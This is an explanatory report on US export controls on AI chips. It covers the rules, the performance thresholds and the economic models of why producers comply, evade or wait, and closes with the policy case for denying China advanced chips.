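# AI chip export controls and the incentives of compliant and non-compliant producers

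## What the controls restrict and which producers they bind

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on who may buy the processors used to train and run large AI systems. The United States has the most far-reaching controls, aimed mainly at China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring licences to send China the most powerful data-centre chips and certain machines used to make them. BIS (2023) later said it imposed the controls because advanced computing helps China modernise its armed forces and extend its surveillance, and because AI models can improve the design of weapons.

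BIS has revised the rules repeatedly since, often to close gaps that sellers or buyers had found. The controls have come to resemble an industry-wide permit system more than a list of closed destinations. A sale can now depend on a laboratory test of the chip or on whether BIS has approved the firm that designed it.

In this report, "producer" covers the five kinds of firm that make AI hardware: chip designers, foundries (factories that make chips to order), packagers, toolmakers and server makers. A compliant producer is subject to the controls and meets their requirements on licences, certificates and customer checks.

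### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, which many AI companies bought from 2022 onwards to train their models, shows how chip production is divided among companies. Nvidia designs the chip in California but owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which a few specialist firms sell, and send the finished design to a foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with American, Dutch and Japanese machines. Of the companies that supply these machines, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the latest lithography systems, which cutting-edge AI chips need, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

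A finished wafer holds dozens of small rectangles of silicon called dies. A packager mounts the die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, then seals and tests the package. The packager may be the foundry itself or an independent firm, called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company). Server makers build the packaged chips into computers, typically eight to a machine. Distributors and resellers pass the machines on, often across several borders, to data centres that install hundreds or thousands of them.

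The data centre's owner may use the chips or rent them out. A customer that rents them has remote access, meaning it sends its work over a network and gets the results back without any chip entering its country.

### The legal instruments

BIS keeps a catalogue of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List, which puts AI chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. To send such an item to a country that its entry covers, the seller needs BIS's permission for that transaction, called an export licence. A licence can also be needed after the first sale, to move a chip from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or to hand it to someone else inside the same country (a transfer).

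CSIS separates controls on listed items from controls on buyers, uses and services. A use control can cover unlisted goods if the seller knows they will be used to make advanced chips in China. A service control applies to Americans who help a Chinese factory make such chips, even when all the factory's equipment is foreign.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance the standard it will use to judge licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses an application unless there is an exceptional reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it decides each application on its merits. The standard affects whether firms apply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions. The agency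 forecast 100 more applications a year because firms are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for US lawmakers, BIS clarified in 2023 that a presumption of denial still leaves room for individual approvals.

The licence review standard depends on the destination's country group. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. The chip rules name Macau separately. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Belarus, Cuba, Iran and North Korea among the other members. The licence requirement extends beyond D:5. Until November 2026 it covered about 40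 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and buyers outside D:5 generally got a presumption of approval.

Since November 2023, sellers of controlled chips have needed a licence to supply any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in D:5 or Macau, wherever the chips are going. A sale to a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia therefore needs a licence. Some exporters seem to have overlooked this in 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing a different, newer rule. National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS told them that the headquarters test had applied all along.

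The Entity List names companies, institutions and people that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, is the best-known entry. Naming is precise but leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that a listing covered only the named parts and subsidiaries of a firm. When Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor resumed buying American technology.

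The controls would have little effect if they stopped at the US border, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can treat a foreign-made item as American and require a licence for it if the factory used US technology or software, or equipment that is itself a product of US technology. Almost every advanced foundry uses some American equipment, so the rule can reach almost every advanced chip. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to Huawei by requiring a licence from any firm in the world that used US tools to make Huawei's chips, and in 2022 it applied the rule to advanced AI chips for China. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any US-origin chip. CSIS reads the definition of a US-origin chip as covering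 effectively every chip in the world.

The United States relies on this rule because its allies have no equivalent. Allies license exports under their own laws, and the Netherlands and Japan began requiring licences to export some chipmaking equipment in 2023. But no allied government had publicly listed Chinese AI and chip firms the way the United States has. ASML is therefore subject to Dutch law and, for some machines, American law too.

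### Where the law meets the supply chain

Export controls apply to chipmaking equipment as well as chips. BIS requires licences to export this equipment to China, and for a few weeks in 2025 it also required them for electronic design automation (EDA) software. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS dropped the software requirement in July, after China agreed in trade negotiations to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

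A designer such as Nvidia must get a licence for its own exports. Since January 2025, the controls have also affected it as a customer of foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put new checks on foundries and packagers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries and packagers must now presume that any advanced logic chip they handle is a controlled data-centre chip that needs a licence, unless they can show otherwise. They usually do this by relying on a designer that BIS has approved, or one with provisional "authorized" status, which BIS extended in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026).

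The presumption exists because Huawei had used other design firms as fronts to get TSMC to make its Ascend AI chips, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and a foundry that took its customers at their word had no reason to refuse. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China later complained to BIS that its 2025 announcements had left foundries unsure whether they still had to run the checks on designers outside China.

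The same presumption applies to packagers, and since December 2024 BIS has also controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. The controls also bind server makers, because entry 4A090 covers computers that contain a listed chip. Resellers are subject to the rules on reexport and transfer, and their liability often depends on what they knew. BIS publishes "red flags" that should make a seller ask questions, but the Congressional Research Service says the "knowledge" standard limits how far a firm is liable for where its exports end up.

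The data centre was for years the loose end. BIS had advised that a firm selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts, and so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could apparently rent one in a neighbouring country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for large-scale renting of this kind. (Since September 2026 US agencies have written "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they used to write "AI", under Executive Order 14434. The chips are the same.)

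### How BIS measures a chip

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mostly on one number, total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. These steps make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The industry counts each step as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula, so TPP can also be calculated by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest control. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate from TechCrunch, that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or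 16,000 each.

Multiplying by bit length puts chips with different number formats on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several formats, BIS takes the highest score. Some chips can also process sparse matrices, which contain many zeros, faster by skipping the zeros. For these chips, BIS counts only the speed on dense matrices, though makers often advertise the higher sparse figure.

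A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around, because a buyer could combine several small, powerful chips to match one large one. The controls therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic silicon, counting only dies with modern non-planar transistors.

BIS adopted this test to correct a mistake in its 2022 rule, which restricted chips based on both their performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia kept the A100's performance, cut its link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link test and adopted performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

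Since then entry 3A090 has had two bands. Band "a" covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Band "b" covers chips outside band "a" that have either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 on a 400 square millimetre die has a density of 6.0, which puts it in band "a". On an 800 square millimetre die its density is 3.0, which puts it in band "b". If the designer also cuts its TPP to 2,300, the chip is outside both bands. Chips designed to fall just below a limit are called threshold chips. Nvidia announced one for China, the H20, in November 2023, after BIS had controlled the A800 and H800.

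The entry does not cover gaming cards and other chips below 4,800 TPP if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters a good deal for running AI models, as opposed to training them. When BIS eased its review standard in January 2026, it set ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H100, at 15,840 TPP, would fall well below the first ceiling.

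### Three kinds of non-compliant producer

People in this debate use "non-compliant" for firms in quite different positions.

Some producers break controls that bind them. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. The Congressional Research Service puts the penalties at about $213 million.

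Other producers have broken no rules but lack an approval that their customers or suppliers now need. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of Israeli designers of advanced chips. Israel is not among the countries whose firms can hold provisional "authorized" status, so a foundry needs a licence to ship these designers their own chips unless BIS has already approved them individually.

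Other producers make chips without American permission and have little prospect of getting it. Huawei, with its Ascend line, is the main example. It is hard to separate from outright violators, because BIS regards the Ascend chips as the product of a violation. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone who uses them "risks violating" US rules. But Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and BIS has little left to take away from it.

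The same measure can therefore have opposite effects on different producers. A bigger fine gives a firm like Cadence a reason to check its customers, but it does not help an Israeli designer who needs BIS to process an application. It has little effect on Huawei, which stands to gain when a stricter rule keeps American chips out of China.

### The steps since 2022

| Date | What BIS did | Source |
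|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for top AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for advanced chipmaking tools going to China | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | Replaced the link-speed test with performance density, which caught the A800 and H800, and widened the licence area to 43 countries | Mondaq |
| December 2024 | Extended the foreign direct product rule, controlled high-bandwidth memory and added 140 firms to the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
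| January 2025 | Issued the foundry checks and the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it decided in May 2025 not to enforce | Congressional Research Service |
| April to August 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, then approved sales to China in return for 15% of the proceeds | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2026 | Moved H200-class chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions | Bureau of Industry and Security |
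| April 2026 | Moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale remote access and for chips going to five more countries, tightened the foundry checks and rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

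## What a producer gains or loses by complying, evading or waiting

Every step in that table changed what a producer could earn by complying, evading, or waiting for the rules to change again. Four small models cover most of the arithmetic behind those choices: evasion, undercutting and backfill, certification, and buying ahead or waiting. The worked examples use illustrative round numbers to show which quantities matter and by how much, not to estimate any real firm's costs. Each model assumes that a firm maximises expected profit, meaning the average of the possible profits, weighted by their probabilities. Real managers also worry about prison and bankruptcy, which the models leave out, and this omission matters most for evasion.

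### Evasion

The model of evasion comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in general. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

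For a shipment of chips, evasion pays when:

(1 − p) × G > p × (L + F)

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch the shipment, G is the extra profit from selling to a forbidden buyer instead of a lawful one, L is the value of the goods the smuggler loses, and F is the fine.

Suppose smuggling a $10 million shipment would bring $4 million in extra profit. If the authorities catch it, they seize the goods and fine the smuggler twice their value. Smuggling is then profitable on average if the chance of being caught, p, satisfies (1 − p) × 4 > p × (10 + 20), which means p must be below 4/34, or about 12%.

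The maximum civil fine for a large shipment that violates export controls is twice the shipment's value. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls caps the fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's *Penalties* page gives the fixed amount, adjusted for inflation, as $374,474 from January 2025. That figure still applies in 2026 because a government shutdown left the budget office without the price data it needed for the annual increase, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* counts export control penalties among those affected. The fixed amount is the higher limit only for sales below about $187,000, which is less than the price of a single top-end AI server.

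Wilful violations are also crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Under the U.S. Code, a convicted offender must forfeit the proceeds, and BIS can bar the offender from exporting for up to ten years.

The break-even chance depends heavily on who the smuggler is and on when the authorities step in. These are variations on the same illustrative shipment:

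| What happens if the authorities catch the smuggler | Loss | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure and a fine of twice the value | $30m | 12% |
| Seizure and a fine of four times the value | $50m | 7% |
| Seizure, but the smuggler has no money to pay a fine | $10m | 29% |
| A fine of twice the value, after the smuggler has delivered the goods and kept the $4m profit | $20m | 20% |
| Seizure, a fine of twice the value, and the loss of lawful business worth $500m | $530m | Under 1% |

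The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, a bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act, would raise the maximum fine to four times the value of the transaction and the fixed amount to $1.2 million. Legislation to raise fines was still pending in September 2026, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. Doubling the fine would not halve the chance of being caught at which smuggling breaks even, because a smuggler who is caught loses the goods and the profit whatever the fine is.

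The same statute gives an established exporter and a shell company different incentives. The exporter would lose years of lawful sales if BIS barred it from trading, so even a small risk should deter it. A shell company set up only to buy a batch of servers can disappear without paying a fine, so only seizure and prison affect its owners. Fixed fines also deter little on large shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* describes a Taiwanese penalty that includes a fine of about $92,500. That fine would leave the break-even chance for a $10 million shipment at 28%, almost the same as with no fine, so any deterrent in such a law has to come from the prison term.

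Raising the chance of detection deters smuggling more than raising the fine by the same proportion. If p is 10%, the smuggler's expected profit is $0.6 million (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 30). Doubling the fine turns that into an expected loss of $1.4 million, and doubling p turns it into an expected loss of $2.8 million. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed the probability of conviction matters more than the severity of punishment, and said no prominent theory explained why. In this example, seizure is enough to explain it, because a higher p increases the smuggler's expected losses of goods and profit as well as fines.

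Detecting violations costs the government more than raising fines, because detection takes investigators, while Congress can raise a fine by changing a few words of law. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, asked a House subcommittee for both stronger detection and higher fines, saying that his resources were "spread thin" and that current fines were "not enough to punish and deter" offenders (Peters, 2026).

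### Undercutting by a reseller that skips the checks

Resellers, most of whom are not smugglers, decide how carefully to check their customers, and checking costs money. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) shows some of what checking involves. BIS increased the penalty on Lambda Research, a small American software firm, because the firm had no written procedures, trained staff, designated compliance officer or timely legal advice. The firm also had to keep screening existing customers, since one was added to the Entity List after becoming a customer.

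If two resellers buy servers for $500,000 each and want a margin of $25,000 per server, one that spends $10,000 per server on export checks must charge $535,000, while one that skips the checks charges $525,000. The machines are the same, so even honest buyers with no interest in export law will choose the cheaper one, and the careful reseller loses lawful sales.

Some of the careless reseller's servers will go to forbidden buyers, and BIS may trace them back and fine the reseller up to twice the price, or $1.05 million. But the reseller saves $10,000 on every sale, so it comes out ahead as long as fewer than about one sale in a hundred ends in the maximum fine. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that too many businesses had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business", according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, though he said this had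 since changed dramatically.

Suppliers, as well as fines, can remove the careless reseller's advantage. If Nvidia or a server maker stops supplying the reseller, it loses its margin on every future sale, including lawful ones. This loss works like the $500 million of lawful business in the evasion table, and BIS doesn't have to prove anything. But the supplier has to give up a customer that may be buying a lot of servers.

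### Why smuggled chips cost more than lawful ones

A careless reseller sells servers at a discount, but a forbidden buyer pays far more than the lawful price for the same server because the smuggler has to recover the cost of shipments that don't arrive.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked this out for illegal drugs. They assumed competing suppliers with constant unit costs, so that the price settles where expected profit is zero:

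price = (c + A) × (1 + θ) + θ × F

In this formula, c is what the goods would cost legally, A is what the smuggler spends to avoid detection, F is the fine, and θ (theta) is the odds of capture, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of capture. On average, θ shipments are lost for every one that arrives, and the price has to cover those losses and the resulting fines.

Working from p to the price gives the same result for the $10 million shipment. At a p of 4/34, the odds are 4 to 30, or 0.133. With nothing spent on avoidance, the price is $11.33 million for the goods and seizures plus $2.67 million for expected fines. The total of $14 million includes the same $4 million premium that made evasion break even. If the authorities raise p to 20%, the price rises to $17.5 million and smuggling breaks even again. G therefore rises with enforcement, so enforcement cannot simply outweigh it.

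Tougher enforcement reduces smuggling by raising the price, which fewer buyers will pay. How many drop out depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity sold for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is −0.5, roughly what Becker and colleagues use for drugs, a price rise from $14 million to $17.5 million cuts the volume by about a tenth and increases total spending on smuggled goods by about a tenth. If the elasticity is −2, the volume falls by more than a third and spending falls by a fifth. Smugglers who avoid capture also make more per shipment when penalties rise, because the price goes up for everyone and they pay no fine.

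Demand for AI chips is probably more elastic than demand for drugs, since buyers have alternatives. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, found that some Chinese companies that could no longer afford to buy were looking into renting. Closing off the alternatives makes the remaining demand less elastic, so the new licence requirement for large-scale remote access could push up the price of smuggled servers even if BIS does nothing more about smuggling.

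Becker and colleagues concluded that when demand is inelastic, prohibition is not worthwhile unless an extra unit of consumption harms society. This conclusion applies poorly to export controls. Their model counts the extra cost of smuggling as a loss to society, which suits drugs because the buyers and the government belong to the same country. But when a Chinese company pays double for a server, the US government may count the extra cost as a success.

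The Standard put a B300, a server with eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips, at about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China. If smugglers had no other expenses, that premium would cover seizures and fines if the authorities caught about one server in five. But smugglers also pay commissions and lose time on failed deals. Caijing magazine's October 2026 report on the trade, *倒卖B300*, describes a dealer who spent two months in Shenzhen without completing a sale. One owner would sell him a single server only if he also signed for eight more to be delivered later, and would-be buyers sent him fake bank records. Each extra middleman shields the owner a little more from the law but wants a commission. Courts won't enforce these contracts, so everyone involved also spends time working out who is lying.

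By November 2026 the prices were far higher. Sellers quoted Washington Post reporters $3 million to $3.4 million per server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Under the formula, a $3 million price would imply that the authorities were catching about six servers in ten, which is hard to believe when sellers advertise on social media. A shortage is a better explanation. If smugglers cannot get more servers at any price, the price rises to the most that any buyer will pay, and anyone who already holds stock keeps the difference. Some of the quotes may also not be real offers. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports a warning from people in the trade that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers.

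### The backfill share

A compliant producer that gives up a sale may simply hand it to a competitor. The backfill share measures how often this happens:

backfill share = rivals' extra sales ÷ sales the compliant producer gave up

If a rule makes a designer give up sales of 100,000 chips a year, and rivals sell 30,000 more than they would have without it, the backfill share is 0.3. At a share of 0, buyers go without the 100,000 chips. At a share of 1, they get as many chips as before, but the compliant producer still loses the revenue.

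Backfill, the extra sales a rival makes because of a control, is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what the rival would have sold without the control. A rival whose sales double after a new control might have doubled them anyway, because its chips improved or because its government told local companies to buy them. Counting all of its growth as backfill makes the control look less effective than it was.

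The backfill share also depends on the unit. If each of the rival's 30,000 chips has half the TPP of the chips they replace, the share is 0.3 in chips and 0.15 in computing power. It differs again in dollars if the rival's chips are cheaper. Computing power is the relevant measure for someone worried about Chinese military AI, and dollars are the relevant measure for someone worried about Nvidia's research budget, so the two can disagree about a control even when they agree on the facts.

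Smuggled Nvidia chips don't count as backfill, because Nvidia made them and a lawful customer paid for them. But they reduce the number of sales Nvidia lost. If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips reached the same buyers through a third country, Nvidia lost 90,000 sales and the backfill share is 0.33.

The backfill share will usually grow with time. A rival with no spare factory capacity cannot make more chips next month, but it can build a factory if it expects the demand to last. Its early customers also help it fix its software. A temporary control and a permanent one can therefore have the same backfill share in the first year but very different shares in the fifth.

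### Certification

Some proposals would let producers sell in a market only if their chips are certified, for instance as having a given security feature. Whether a producer certifies its chips depends on how much of its market it would otherwise lose.

Suppose a group of member countries holds a share s of world demand and bars uncertified chips. A producer could sell Q chips a year if every market were open to it, with a margin of m on each. Certification adds a cost of c per chip. If the producer certifies, it earns Q × (m − c). If it does not, it keeps only the markets outside the group and earns (1 − s) × Q × m. Certifying pays when:

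c < s × m

With an illustrative s of 0.7 and m of $15,000, the producer will certify if doing so adds less than $10,500 to the cost of a chip, so even an expensive security feature could be worth adding.

Suppose the group starts small and the requirement at first covers only a fraction f of its members' markets. The most a producer will pay per chip then falls to f × s × m. If f is 0.1, the producer stands to lose 7% of its sales and will pay at most $1,050 per chip. A feature that costs $5,000 per chip would not be worth adding until coverage reached about 48%.

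The inequality assumes that the producer charges the same price and has the same market share in every market. The second assumption fails for a company like Huawei, which sells mostly in China and so has little to lose from a ban in the member countries. If only 5% of its sales are there, its limit is $750 per chip, however large the members' share of world demand. Producers that already sell mainly to the countries requiring a certificate respond to it most strongly.

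Some buyers outside the group might also pay more for a chip without the feature, for example because they distrust anything that could report its location. If that premium is u, the producer certifies only if c is less than s × m − (1 − s) × u. With u at $5,000, the limit under full coverage falls from $10,500 to $9,000, which changes little. In the first phase, with only 7% of sales at stake, the limit is below zero, and the producer would refuse even a free certificate. A premium of about $1,130 is enough to bring the first-phase limit to zero.

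The producer can escape this trade-off if it can cheaply make two versions of the chip. It then puts the feature only in chips sold to members, and each of those is worth certifying if c is less than m ($15,000), whatever the coverage. Phasing then no longer weakens the incentive, but the chips sold everywhere else have no security feature. If the feature is built into the silicon, a second version requires a second design and a second set of tests, so a producer is more likely to make two versions when the feature is in firmware, the software built into the chip.

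The analysis so far assumes a truthful certificate, but a producer could also certify falsely and save the $5,000. If the chip sells for $30,000 and a false certificate brings a fine of twice the price, lying saves money on average when the chance of discovery is below about 8%. The U.S. Code already makes false or misleading export certifications unlawful. It also treats every certification as continuing in effect, so a firm must tell the Commerce Department when a material fact changes. A producer that certified honestly in January can be in violation by June if it learns that a feature has stopped working and does not report it.

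### Buying ahead of a control

When a government announces a control before it takes effect, buyers can stock up on chips. But chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and buyers could spend the money on other things.

Suppose capital costs 10% a year and the price of a chip in an uncontrolled market falls by 30% a year. A buyer who stores a $30,000 chip for a year has spent the equivalent of $33,000 by the end of it. Without the control, the same chip would by then cost $21,000. Storing it was worthwhile only if the control has pushed the buyer's price above $33,000, which is 1.57 times the uncontrolled price. In general, storing for a year pays when:

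controlled price ÷ uncontrolled price > (1 + r) ÷ (1 − d)

where r is the cost of capital and d is the yearly fall in price. The hurdle rises quickly with time, from about 1.25 for six months to about 2.5 for two years. It is also higher if the control might never arrive. A buyer who sees a 50% chance that the government drops the rule needs a controlled price of about 2.14 times the uncontrolled one to justify a year's storage.

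The "controlled price" is what the buyer would have to pay once the rule applies, which may be a smuggler's price. In July 2025, smuggled servers with Nvidia's B200 chips cost about 50% more in China than in the United States, according to Financial Times findings reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. That is just below the hurdle. In April 2026, B300 prices were about 80% above the US level, which exceeds it.

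The assumption of a 30% fall looks doubtful for 2026. The Standard reported that the US price of a B300 server had risen 10% since late 2025, from about $500,000 to $550,000. If prices rise by 10% a year and capital costs 10%, the hurdle is 1.0, and storing chips costs nothing even if no control ever comes. Stockpiling is therefore most attractive in a shortage, when lawful customers competing for the same chips need them most.

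A buyer that installs chips on arrival instead of storing them also earns something from them during the year, which lowers the hurdle further. The pure storage condition fits resellers, and producers that stockpile components such as high-bandwidth memory.

### Waiting for a rule to change

A producer that redesigns a chip to meet a new rule cannot get back the money it spent if the government then withdraws the rule. This gives the producer a reason to wait even when redesigning looks profitable.

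Suppose a producer can redesign its chip to comply with an export rule. The redesign costs $100 million and would bring in $200 million if the rule stays. If the government reverses the rule, the redesign is worthless, because the producer can go back to selling its old chip. If the producer puts the chance of reversal at 40%, redesigning now has an expected profit of $20 million (0.6 × 200 − 100).

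It could instead wait a year. If the rule is gone by then, it has lost nothing. If the rule is still there, it redesigns, but the new chip brings in $160 million instead of $200 million because it has missed a year of sales. The expected profit is 0.6 × (160 − 100), or $36 million, which is worth about $33 million today with capital at 10%. That is about $13 million more than the expected profit from redesigning now. Economists call this difference the option value of waiting.

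In this example, the producer should redesign at once if it thinks the chance of reversal is below about 31%. Above that, it does better to wait, although redesigning now would still be profitable on average at any chance up to 50%. If a government has reversed its rules before, even firms that fully intend to comply will therefore be slower to comply with the next one. The US government gave firms good reason to doubt that its rules would last in 2025, when it decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and let the H20 back into China within months of restricting it.

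A reversal can also hurt smugglers by leaving them with stock that cost them more than the lawful price. Tom's Hardware reported that the market for smuggled chips quietened in July 2025 after Nvidia said the US government would soon start granting licences for the H20. Some buyers still wanted the faster B200, which stayed banned.

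## The case for denying chips and closing the gaps

Firms have the most reason to evade an export control, or to wait it out, when they expect gaps in it or a change of policy. One camp in Washington wants to remove both reasons by denying China advanced AI chips and responding to each leak with tighter rules and more enforcement.

Both Democrats and Republicans support denying China advanced chips and closing gaps in the controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, and the first AI chip controls followed three weeks later. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 rule on remote access as a step towards "closing dangerous export control loopholes", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict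 China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, refers to remarks in which Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep the chips from China.

Congress may go further. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to limit remote access. Leah Fahy of the consultancy Capital Economics expects the annual defence bill to include chip tracking and more limits on remote access, according to *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* in The Straits Times.

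### Why refuse

The argument for denying chips starts with their scarcity. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and every answer the model then gives takes more computing. Researchers can change jobs and anyone can read a published method, but the best chips come from a few factories, and nearly all of them are subject to American law. Chips are therefore the part of AI development that a government can most easily count and withhold.

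Chinese companies behave as if they are short of chips. They pay smugglers' prices for them and also rent computing power remotely. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If the estimate is right, Chinese companies would have to increase their other computing capacity by a third to replace the rented quarter, or by half to replace a rented third.

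But the estimate is hard to check. Malaysia has gained more than any of its neighbours from the region's data-centre boom, and its trade ministry does not yet know which Chinese customers its operators serve. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes an analyst who finds this understandable, because nobody had previously required operators to disclose their customers.

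Refusing sales also appears to cost compliant producers little while chips are scarce. Suppose a designer gives up sales of 100,000 chips to Chinese buyers at $32,000 each, and the next customers in the queue will pay $30,000. It loses $200 million of the $3.2 billion in sales, because it would have sold every chip it could make either way. If there is no queue, it loses its whole margin on each chip, or $1.5 billion in total at the $15,000 margin used earlier. The argument therefore depends on chips staying scarce, and The Straits Times mentions forecasts that the boom in AI exports will cool in 2027.

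Supporters of denial also hold that Chinese factories, which cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, will not soon replace the chips that export controls block. The share they replace usually grows with time, so this argument is most persuasive to people who think the next few years of AI development matter more than the following ten.

Critics reply that Chinese models keep improving anyway. In July 2026 the Chinese AI company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap between freely downloadable models and the best American ones. But Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300, which American firms may not sell to China. If he is right, these companies advanced on American hardware that they rented or bought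 from smugglers to get around the controls, which would support the case for denial.

Supporters of chip controls treat such leaks as a failure of enforcement. A leaky control still makes some buyers pay more and others go without, while dropping it would let all of them buy at the ordinary price. This is a good reply to the claim that smuggling proves controls are useless, but it doesn't show that every gap is worth closing. Each new measure burdens lawful firms, and the remaining gaps may let through less computing power than the one just closed.

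Rented computing was a large gap that the earlier controls had helped create. As Chinese companies lost access to the chips themselves, demand moved to nearby data centres, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

The Trump administration put much of this position into law with the remote access rule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS justified the rule by citing the danger that adversaries would use large amounts of computing power to speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure and upset military balances.

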